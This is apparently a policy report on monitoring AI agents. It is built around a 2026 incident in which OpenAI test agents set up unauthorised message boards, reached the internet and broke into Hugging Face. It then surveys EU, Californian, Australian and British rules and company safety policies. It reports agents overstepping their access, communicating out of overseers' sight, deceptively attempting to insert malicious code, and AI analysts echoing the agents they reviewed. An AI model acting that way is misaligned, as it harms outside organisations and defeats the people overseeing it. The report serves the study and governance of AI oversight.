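METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) did not check OpenAI's account of its own response. It covers what the agents did between late June and 13 July, and its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response.

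According to OpenAI, people at the company had noticed warning signs on three occasions before the agents reached Hugging Face. The 27 June alert supports Singh most clearly. A tool detected the activity and responders correctly identified its source, but the test continued. OpenAI does not explain why staff thought the test could continue.

According to METR, OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July. By then, the company's staff had collectively seen agents communicate without permission and reach the internet, and had found a serious compromise of an internal service. But the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They repaired the damaged service. The agents then found another weakness and set up a new message board the next day.

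Someone with all three findings and the power to refuse a restart might well have refused, but could also have decided that the repairs were enough. Singh compares the decision to the period before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, when engineers and managers repeatedly judged technical problems to be manageable until those judgements became grounds for accepting more problems.

Authority was also divided between the companies. On 13 July, Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but stopping them from running was up to OpenAI, which did not yet know that the agents were involved and did not begin stopping them for another six days. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, had already stopped early on 12 July. METR suspects that an external process ended them but could not establish the cause.

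Responders began stopping the tests more than five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. In the meantime, the agents extended their access to OpenAI's internal systems.

### Would better monitors have been enough?

The incident also supports the case for automated reading. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the first detection of the attack to a system that uses a language model to separate security signals from background noise. The company's responders then used an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 log entries, according to the technology news site The Stack.

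METR's three investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI's offices to review about 1,300 transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. METR therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, and thought the investigation would not have been feasible in six days without them.

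The AI analysts were unreliable, however. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another described an agent's attempt to insert malicious code at Hugging Face without making clear that the attempt was malicious and deceptive. The analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and METR expects that they made other errors it has not found. They produced well over a thousand pages, too much for the investigators to check thoroughly. A company that relies on monitors to read transcripts should therefore have people read some of the originals, especially before deciding that an alert is harmless.

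OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning text, but it was not running them on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

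Even a timely alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. They had already seen one on 27 June and let the test continue. They might have been more likely to stop it if an alert had quoted the agents' plans instead of describing network traffic, but a retrospective test can't show how they would have reacted.

OpenAI now requires responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Unlike the old advice, this rule puts the burden on whoever wants to continue the test rather than on whoever wants to stop it. If the rule had applied on 27 June and OpenAI had rated the alert as severe enough, the responders would have had to pause the test, because they had confirmed that the activity was real.

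OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces a concern. Together the two limits allow about an hour, compared with more than five and a half hours on 19 July. An agent that takes six actions a minute could take 360 in an hour, and hundreds of agents took part in this attack. The company is working on ways to end a test automatically if nobody answers, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

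With automatic shutdown, people would no longer have to make the most urgent decision, but false alarms would stop some legitimate work. People would still have to decide when to restart, which is the decision that went wrong on 7 July. OpenAI says it is clarifying who can approve a restart, but its published plan does not name that person or team, nor does it give the safety team the veto that Singh proposes.

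## What laws and public standards require

OpenAI wrote its 30-minute pause rule for its own staff and could drop it at any time. A law is harder to drop, and several laws and public codes now deal with monitoring AI systems. None of the main ones sets a numerical requirement for a monitor's performance, such as a maximum miss rate.

### What turns a practice into a standard

A safety standard is a published requirement precise enough for someone to check whether an organisation has met it. A requirement to "monitor your agents appropriately" is too vague, because a company that reads 0.2% of its agents' sessions and one that reads all of them could both claim to comply.

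The following invented rule for the disk-space agent would be precise enough. A monitor must check every command that deletes data before it runs, and must miss no more than 5% of the harmful deletions in a test set that an outside laboratory keeps secret. The laboratory repeats the test every year. A company whose monitor fails must remove its agents' permission to delete data until the monitor passes.

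The rule contains a requirement, a test, someone outside the company to run the test, and a consequence for failing. Without the test, the company and its critics could argue indefinitely about whether the monitor works. If the company ran the test itself, it could choose easy cases. If failing had no consequence, a company with a bad monitor could leave it unfixed.

Public texts about AI range from pledges to laws, and a company that breaks a pledge risks only its reputation. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III. In October 2026 the White House and some of the leading AI companies released the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is also voluntary. Londono (2026) describes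 it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation.

Guidance is advice that an organisation may ignore. A company that signs a voluntary code commits to more, and a regulator may accept following the code as a way to comply with a law. A formal technical standard comes from a recognised standards body, and an auditor can often certify a company against it. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certificate shows that the company has procedures, but a company can follow its procedures and still have a monitor that misses many risky actions.

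A regulator or a court can force a company to act only if a law allows it. Laws can also give legal effect to technical standards. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. This works only if the standard suits the technology. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that most standards for managing AI risk predate today's general-purpose models and assume systems built for one narrow task.

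### Which agents the rules cover

The AI Act's duties on logging, human oversight and monitoring apply to "high-risk" systems, mostly those used in listed areas such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be covered, but one that frees space on an ordinary company's server would not, even if deleting db_old could cripple the company.

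The Act, as adopted in 2024, scheduled most of these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas, after delays to the technical standards companies were supposed to use.

A separate part of the Act covers developers of general-purpose models. It classifies the most advanced of these models as having "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations belongs in this class. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice, sets out one way for developers of systemic-risk models to comply. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

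According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. Developers may show compliance without following the Code. Meta declined to sign it in 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

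California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

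SB 53 and the European Code would both cover the developer of the disk-space agent's model if the model was large enough. Neither applies to the company that runs the agent on its server. The Code does expect developers to consider the software that they can reasonably foresee others building their model into.

The Australian Government has instead made rules for organisations that use agents. An addendum to its AI technical standard sets out how government agencies should handle AI agents, and criterion AGT.8 covers monitoring. The US government also has requirements for its own agencies. Rao and colleagues note that a White House budget office memorandum refers to continuous monitoring of AI by federal agencies.

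Of the four main texts, only the Australian standard would require anyone to monitor the disk-space agent, and only if an Australian government agency was using it. The loss of the customer database might still be punishable under other laws, such as those on personal data.

### What the texts require of a monitor

A usable standard has to settle which activity someone must monitor, who does it, when, how well and with what proof.

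| Question | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | Australian criterion AGT.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which activity? | Events during the system's operation | The model's inputs and outputs, if the developer chooses this measure | Left to the developer, within its plan for catastrophic risks | Each agent and its interactions with its surroundings |
| Monitored by whom? | The organisation using the system, through people it assigns | The model's developer | The model's developer | The government agency |
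| When? | While the system is in use | As appropriate, throughout the model's life | Left to the developer | Continuously |
| How well? | People must be able to oversee it "effectively" | "Appropriate" and "sufficiently robust" | Left to the developer | No level given |
| What proof? | Logs and technical documents | A report to the EU's AI Office | A published framework and incident reports | None in this criterion |

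The AI Act divides duties between the provider that builds a system and the deployer that uses it. The provider must design the system so that it can log events automatically and people can oversee it. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its decisions and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

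A stop button alone would not satisfy these duties, so they answer part of Passi and Singh's criticism of oversight. The Act also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much. Dissanayake's participants missed most of the hidden errors despite a warning about the limits of the automatic check.

A log is useful only if someone reads it before it is deleted, but a company could record every action and keep the records for the minimum six months without any monitor examining them. The deployer's separate duty to monitor should prevent complete neglect, though how much monitoring it requires depends largely on the provider's instructions. Six months can also be too short. Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that one of its models had entered an outside system in January, and a company that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted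 the evidence by then.

The European Commission's Code mentions monitoring most directly in Measure 5.1, which requires developers that sign the Code to put in place "appropriate" safety measures. It gives eight examples, the second of which is "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs". Others include training the model to refuse some requests and releasing it in stages.

Monitoring is therefore one option among several. A developer that chose it could cover agents' actions, since a command is an output of the model and its result comes back as an input. But Measure 5.1 does not distinguish between checking a command before it runs and reviewing it a month later.

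Measure 3.5 uses "monitoring" more broadly. It requires developers to gather information about a model once it is on the market, to check whether its risks are still acceptable. The eleven suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for finding bugs, privacy-preserving logs and monitoring of reasoning text that outsiders cannot see. Developers that offer their own products built on the model must also monitor it in those products.

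This duty starts when the model goes on the market, so it would not cover a developer's internal use of an unreleased model. Internal use can also be risky, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. Measure 5.1 applies during development but lets the developer choose safeguards other than monitoring. SB 53 addresses internal use more explicitly, requiring the largest developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

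The Code's security rules come closer to requiring full coverage. They treat AI models as possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and spies, and call for tools that detect suspicious activity on "all networks and devices". A developer may substitute another measure only if it achieves the same objective. These security tools can catch a misbehaving agent, as one did at OpenAI on 27 June. But they look for signs of intrusion, so they would probably not flag an authorised agent deleting a folder.

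The Code lists checks for tampering with training data to guard against sabotage by models, and sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself elsewhere. It does not list monitors that read what internal agents do. The Code dates from July 2025, and its drafters recommended updating it about every two years, so a revision could add such monitors.

The Australian criterion is the most specific about agents. Under it, agencies "must" continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their environment. It lists thirteen things this monitoring "may include", among them the sequence of an agent's actions, its use of tools and memory, and whether it stays within its permitted scope. In one example, similar to the db_old case, an agency should closely monitor an agent that it has forbidden to delete emails, audit logs or datasets.

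Because the list is optional, an agency that tracked its agents' error messages and processor use could argue that it had complied, even if nothing checked their deletions. A second criterion recommends but does not require a "control tower", a central system that shows which agents are running, with their risks and costs. This criterion might be the more valuable of the two, because an agency that does not know which agents it has cannot calculate its coverage.

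### Why none of them sets a level

The Code sets numerical requirements for some of developers' duties. They must encrypt stored models with at least 256-bit security, give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and report the most urgent incidents within two days. Safety measures such as monitoring, however, need only be "appropriate", which the Code defines as "suitable and necessary" for their purpose, and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", meaning that they hold up when someone tries to defeat them.

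The developer defines its own levels of risk for each kind of harm and explains which levels it considers acceptable. The levels must be measurable, but they are based mainly on what the model can do. The developer then adds a safety margin, partly in case someone or something disables or bypasses its safeguards. One developer could accept a monitor that misses 10% of harmful actions and another could accept one that misses 40%, provided each could justify its choice.

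The Code links the depth of testing to how much a developer relies on a safeguard. A developer that runs a monitor but argues that its model is too weak to sabotage anything important could test the monitor lightly. If another developer concedes that its model is capable of serious sabotage but argues that the monitor would catch it, the Code calls for much deeper testing, because the safety case depends on the monitor. This rule is sensible and would be a good basis for a numerical rule.

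The tests must also have "external validity", meaning their results should carry over to the real world. A developer can show this by documenting how the test differs from real conditions and how varied the test cases are. A developer that tested its monitor only on easy cases would struggle to meet this condition. But the developer is the first to judge whether its cases are realistic, which Griffin and colleagues consider an open problem.

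A regulator setting a maximum miss rate would face the same problem. Under a 5% limit, the monitor that missed between 0.2% and 23% of attacks in AISI's study would pass or fail depending on the test. The rule would have to specify the test as well as the limit, which would give developers a reason to build monitors for that test. AISI acknowledges in its primer that many monitoring techniques are new and that their "efficacy and limits are poorly understood".

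The NIST report by Rao and colleagues shows that a standard would have little to build on. NIST reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, with experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 experts from companies and universities.

The report concludes that best practices, validated methods and a common vocabulary for monitoring AI systems after deployment are all "nascent". Participants repeatedly called for more guidance. Their unsettled questions include who should monitor, what, how often, why and by what methods. A standard would have to answer most of these. Meanwhile, the market for monitoring tools is growing quickly, so a company can buy a monitor more easily than it can assess how well the monitor works.

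The workshops recorded opinions from the spring of 2025, before the incidents and most of the tests of 2026. The evidence has improved since then, as researchers have measured miss rates for several monitors. But the results mostly show how much those rates vary, which makes it harder to choose a single limit.

Ziosi describes a more general "evidence dilemma" behind this caution. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in policies that don't work, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by requiring companies to produce evidence that can inform later rules.

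The dilemma is weaker for measures that need no new testing method, such as how many agent sessions a monitor reads or how long staff take to respond to an alert. A regulator could already require developers to monitor 99% of their internal agent sessions and to respond to the most serious alerts within an hour. The rule would need to define a session carefully, because OpenAI's coverage differed between its coding agent and its general interface.

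A company could comply with such a rule by using a cheap monitor that reads all traffic but misses almost every risky action. The rule would still stop companies from reading only 0.02% of some traffic, and it would show regulators where monitoring was missing. It would work better if companies also had to disclose their monitor's miss rate and the test used to measure it, with no limit on the rate until testers agree on how to measure it.

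### Reporting incidents

The texts are much more precise about what a developer must do after something goes wrong. Under the European Commission's Code, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company | 5 days |
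| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

Each deadline starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among its agents' files on 20 July 2026, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. The week Hugging Face had already spent dealing with the intrusion would not have counted. Anthropic took seven months to discover what its model had done in January, and that time would not have counted either.

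A company with a poor monitor can therefore report an incident long after it happens and still meet the deadline. In the worst case, the rule gives developers a reason not to look hard for incidents. The Code partly guards against this by requiring developers to search for them, including in police reports, the press and social media. Developers must also report an incident when they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model was involved. These searches would probably reveal that a model had brought down a power grid, but not that it had quietly read a stranger's files. A rule on how much agent activity developers must monitor would reduce this problem further.

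The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company can wait to explain why the safeguards failed until its final report, which is due within 60 days after it resolves the incident. That explanation must include the inputs and outputs that led to the harm and any way the model got past the safeguards. If developers and the AI Office shared what they learned from these reports, they could use real monitoring failures as test cases.

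SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: injury or death after someone tampers with or steals a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and injury or death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that uses deception against its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring", even if no harm results.

Deception counts as this fourth kind of incident only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious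 injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The db_old deletion would not qualify, because the agent deceived nobody and the loss was far short of a catastrophe. A monitor's failure to notice an ordinary harmful action would not qualify either. The Hugging Face incident is harder to classify, because lawyers could disagree about whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether their conduct showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

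Regulators may learn more from events that almost caused harm. The Code uses "near miss" for a situation that could have become a serious incident. A near miss can require a developer to reconsider whether its model is safe enough, but it does not trigger the reporting deadlines.

The British government is considering further measures. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announces that ministers will look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, in connection with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. They are also exploring whether the bill and related rules should protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, against AI systems that evade human oversight. The announcement leaves the details for later, but warns that an incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies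 governments usually prepare for.

### Who checks, and what follows a failure

A developer that signs the European Code must send the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. It also describes every safety measure and its limitations. For its most capable models, the developer must generally update the report at least every six months.

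Under the Code, developers must tell the AI Office about changes that could affect how well safeguards work. The Code gives as one example a model whose reasoning text has become harder for people to read. AISI has measured a trend in this direction, so reports on the newest models should mention it.

The Code normally requires a developer to have qualified independent evaluators test a new model, with enough access, time and computing power. The developer may skip this if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if an early search finds nobody suitable. The evaluators examine the model's risks. The Code does not require them to test the monitors the developer runs on its own agents, though they could do so if the developer's case for safety depended on those monitors.

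According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission can request information, demand access to a model or order its recall. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To use these powers well, a regulator has to be able to tell when a developer's "appropriate" monitor is not good enough. The Code's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and urged the Commission to change how it recruits technical experts, using Britain's AISI as a model.

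California relies more on disclosure. Under what Ziosi calls a "trust but verify" approach, companies design their own ways to manage risk and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. The largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use. Ziosi notes that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed these frameworks should be, and calls for more people and organisations able to evaluate companies' claims.

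SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published. If it does not, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promised in its framework to monitor 99% of its internal agents, that promise would be close to legally binding. This gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer wording, such as "we monitor our agents as appropriate". The penalty is also small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, although a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might do it more harm.

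In Britain, no regulator has these powers over AI developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, finds that the country has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. AISI tests models with developers' consent, and the committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

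The committee lists ten gaps, and a monitoring standard lacks several of the same things. Britain has no agreed thresholds for acceptable risk, no independent verification of safety claims, no mandatory reporting of AI incidents and no power to halt a deployment. The committee also says that controls on developers' internal use of unreleased models are insufficient. This matters for monitoring because a company may be using its own agents before any outsider has tested the model.

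### Britain's plans for best practice

In September 2026 the prime minister committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely and with appropriate transparency. The AI Security Institute has begun with the technical part of this work, publishing *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on 12 October 2026. The paper argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage its risks, especially now that risks appear while developers are still building a model.

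The institute plans to work with developers and others on the practices it considers most urgent, and hopes the results could later inform formal technical standards. It is "not seeking to mandate requirements". The existing texts lack an agreed way to test a monitor, and the institute's work on attack policies and monitorability could help to supply one. Developers may also share more information with the institute because it cannot fine them.

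This plan is weak because a developer could help write a good test and then decline to take it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to explain how existing, proposed and new laws will work together. It suggests Britain may need five kinds of measure at once: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse, and international agreements. A duty to prevent harm would give courts a reason to consider whether a developer's monitoring was adequate, and an agreed test would help them decide.

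A British law would have limited reach on its own. The committee notes that the companies developing most of the leading models are based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. It is therefore collecting evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies.

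## What AI developers commit to in their own policies

No law yet sets a level of performance for monitors, so the most specific published rules come from the companies that build AI agents. Many of these rules appear in frontier safety policies, which state which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Others appear only in announcements, which a company can replace without revising its policy.

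### How a frontier safety policy works

These policies name abilities that could make a model dangerous, such as helping a beginner produce a biological weapon, and usually set a threshold for each. The developer tests its models against these thresholds. When a model reaches one, the developer has to add the matching safeguards. If it can't, most policies require it to delay the release or halt development.

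OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. Before releasing a model that reaches High, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the model's risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must do this during development. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

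METR proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its own that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such policies by December 2025 and compares the policies on nine elements. All twelve companies describe safeguards against misuse of their models and explain how they will update their policies. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development.

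Monitoring the developer's own agents is not one of the nine elements. Most of the policies focus on people who might use a model to make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, so their safeguards are aimed at outsiders. "Monitoring" in a policy can also mean tracking what a model is capable of. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind regularly monitors whether its models are approaching critical levels of capability. It does this by testing the models, which would not reveal that an agent had deleted db_old.

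### Commitments, descriptions and aims

A company's statement about monitoring can be a commitment, a description of what it does now, or an aim. Companies often mix these in the same passage, so readers can easily confuse them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which introduced new monitoring rules on 18 August, contains all three.

| Kind of statement | Example from OpenAI's announcement | What would contradict it |
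|---|---|---|
| Commitment | OpenAI requires monitoring whenever it trains its stronger models by reinforcement learning with tools | One unmonitored training run |
| Description | Classifiers inspect every word or word fragment a model produces | Evidence that this was untrue in August |
| Aim | Staff receive an alert within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces a concern | Nothing, though frequent delays would show that OpenAI was falling short |

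A description of current practice constrains a company's future conduct the least. OpenAI could switch off half of its classifiers in September, and its August description of them would still have been accurate when it was published. A stated aim constrains a company more, because outsiders can ask about it later.

Companies sometimes say clearly when something is an aim rather than a commitment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally this would be a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation. But OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star", so the document does not commit it to producing one for every run.

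### OpenAI

Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. It covers internal use, but only under certain conditions. As the Future of Life Institute reported in July 2025, a High rating for cybersecurity triggers safeguards against a misaligned model when OpenAI uses that model internally on a large scale. An appendix suggests four measures for overseeing such a model:

- an AI monitor that supervises the agent's actions
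- human approval of actions, either by default or when the monitor asks for it
- reasoning text that people can read and that faithfully reflects how the model reached its decision
- a log that nobody can edit, which monitors review afterwards

These safeguards are examples, so OpenAI can choose others. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, welcomed the attention to internal use but objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance. It concluded that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

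The August 2026 rules are firmer about when monitoring must run. They require it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. Since 7 August, OpenAI has also required it for every other use of Astra with tools. The rules still don't set a minimum share of misconduct that the monitors must catch.

These rules are a response to a specific failure. OpenAI had monitored the uses it considered riskiest, mainly internal deployments and frontier training runs, but the model at the centre of the Hugging Face incident was running in neither. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), said the model's monitors were off because the company had underestimated what it could do. Any rule that starts at a capability threshold has this weakness,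 because the safeguard doesn't start if the developer underestimates the model.

A threshold based on Sol would probably have covered that model, which was about the same size. But the developer still has to decide whether a new model is as capable as Sol. Requiring monitoring for every model that uses tools would avoid this judgement, though it would cost more. OpenAI estimates that its monitors add roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity they monitor.

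By November, OpenAI described broader coverage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review to approve each move to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, says that OpenAI now monitors all internal use of its frontier models with tools. Employees who use its coding agent must also, as a rule, run a checker that sends potentially dangerous actions back to them.

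OpenAI relies on different safeguards at each stage. During research, it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use the model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Isolation then offers less protection, so OpenAI relies more on the model's conduct and on monitoring.

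The company also says a central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to notice a problem and give the order.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. If the alert had the highest priority, OpenAI broke its 30-minute pause rule within five weeks of announcing it. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added further barriers.

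### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Both sides of this division include monitoring. One of the policy's thresholds covers AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of acting autonomously and deceiving people. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first to models that AI companies use internally, because such models could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety.

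Under the industry recommendations for these systems, developers should make a strong argument that sabotage will not greatly raise the odds of a global catastrophe. Monitoring or restricting the systems' internal use would probably be part of that argument. Anthropic itself plans to describe its monitoring practices and the overall level of risk in its Risk Reports. It also expects to meet the industry recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

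At this threshold, the policy firmly commits the company to reporting on its monitoring but doesn't specify how much monitoring it must do. A company that read 1% of its agents' sessions and disclosed that figure would meet the reporting requirement, although it would have trouble making a strong argument that its agents were safe.

The plan becomes more demanding if AI can replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic says it will then reach an "eyes on everything" state, keeping central logs of all critical AI development activities and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. This would cover far more than a sample of sessions, but the policy doesn't limit the share of problems the AI can miss.

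It is unclear how firmly Anthropic has committed to this plan. Anthropic introduces it with "We will", which sounds like a commitment. But the policy refers readers to a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap for fuller details of its plans, and calls the goals in that document public goals and "not hard commitments". Anthropic promises to grade its progress on those goals openly and to avoid weakening them merely because it has failed to meet them.

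### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, released in September 2025, includes thresholds for misalignment, which most of the other policies lack. An earlier version, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, said that once a model reasons well enough to undermine human control, automated monitoring of its reasoning text is an effective safeguard. It added that further measures might become necessary if a model could reason in ways that no one can monitor. That qualification matters more now because AISI has found recent models solving harder problems without written reasoning.

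*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind roadmap that tracks coverage, response time and the share of misconduct caught, and strengthens safeguards as models become more capable. A prototype monitor had already reviewed a million tasks by the company's coding agents. Most of the events it flagged came from agents that misunderstood the request or were too eager to complete it. The announcement gives no results or minimum levels for the three measures.

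Meta's Frontier AI Framework (version 1.1, July 2025) covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk, the company will stop development. The framework would not cover an agent that destroyed Meta's own data while trying to help.

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 does include loss of control. According to the Future of Life Institute, its safeguards for this risk are training that makes the model easier to control and a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each session. Both try to influence what the model does, so neither would alert anyone if they failed. xAI also monitors how people use its public chatbot, but this would not cover agents working inside the company.

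The table compares the three companies that have said most about monitoring their own agents.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Policy version 3.4, July 2026 | Framework version 2, April 2025, and monitoring rules, August 2026 | Framework version 3.0, September 2025, and roadmap, June 2026 |
| Is internal use covered? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What is the trigger? | Heavy reliance, wide access and some capacity to deceive | Training or testing with tools at Sol's level, and any use of Astra with tools | Ability to evade detection and to cause harm |
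| Is there a minimum catch rate? | No | No | None in the roadmap's announcement |
| Must the company publish results? | It must discuss its safeguards and their effectiveness every three to six months | Not under the August rules | Not under the roadmap's announcement |

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a separate voluntary scheme for disclosing misconduct by the company's models, along with six reports. Any employee can nominate a case, and if staff disagree about publishing it, an internal safety group decides. The reports can show what a monitor caught, but not what share of misconduct it caught, because nobody can report a case that everyone missed.

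### How monitoring enters a risk rating

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic uses monitoring as one of several reasons for its judgement about risk. For each threat, the company must describe what its models can do and how they behave, list its safeguards, discuss how well these work, and assess the risk that remains. It then rates the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it.

For sabotage by a misaligned model, the argument is expected under the policy to combine limits on what models can access, tests showing that they lack the ability to sabotage unnoticed, evidence that they are not inclined to deceive, and monitoring. When a model is weak, the argument can rely mostly on its lack of ability. As models improve, the argument has to rely more on the other elements.

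That shift had begun by February 2026, when Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) said it did not think the model had reached the relevant threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It wrote the report to avoid relying on that assessment alone.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a monitor can reduce the risk of sabotage. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model will make a serious attempt at sabotage, and a 10% chance that every other safeguard will fail to stop it. The remaining risk is the product of these two chances, 0.2%, multiplied by the monitor's miss rate.

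| Chance of a serious attempt | Chance that other safeguards fail | Share of attempts the monitor misses | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 100% (no monitor) | 0.2% |
| 2% | 10% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 10% | 10% | 0.02% |
| 0.2% | 10% | 100% (no monitor) | 0.02% |

The last two rows have the same risk, although one company has a good monitor and the other has none. A low rating therefore doesn't show that monitoring works, since the company may believe that its model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Readers need to know whether the rating depends on that belief or on the monitor.

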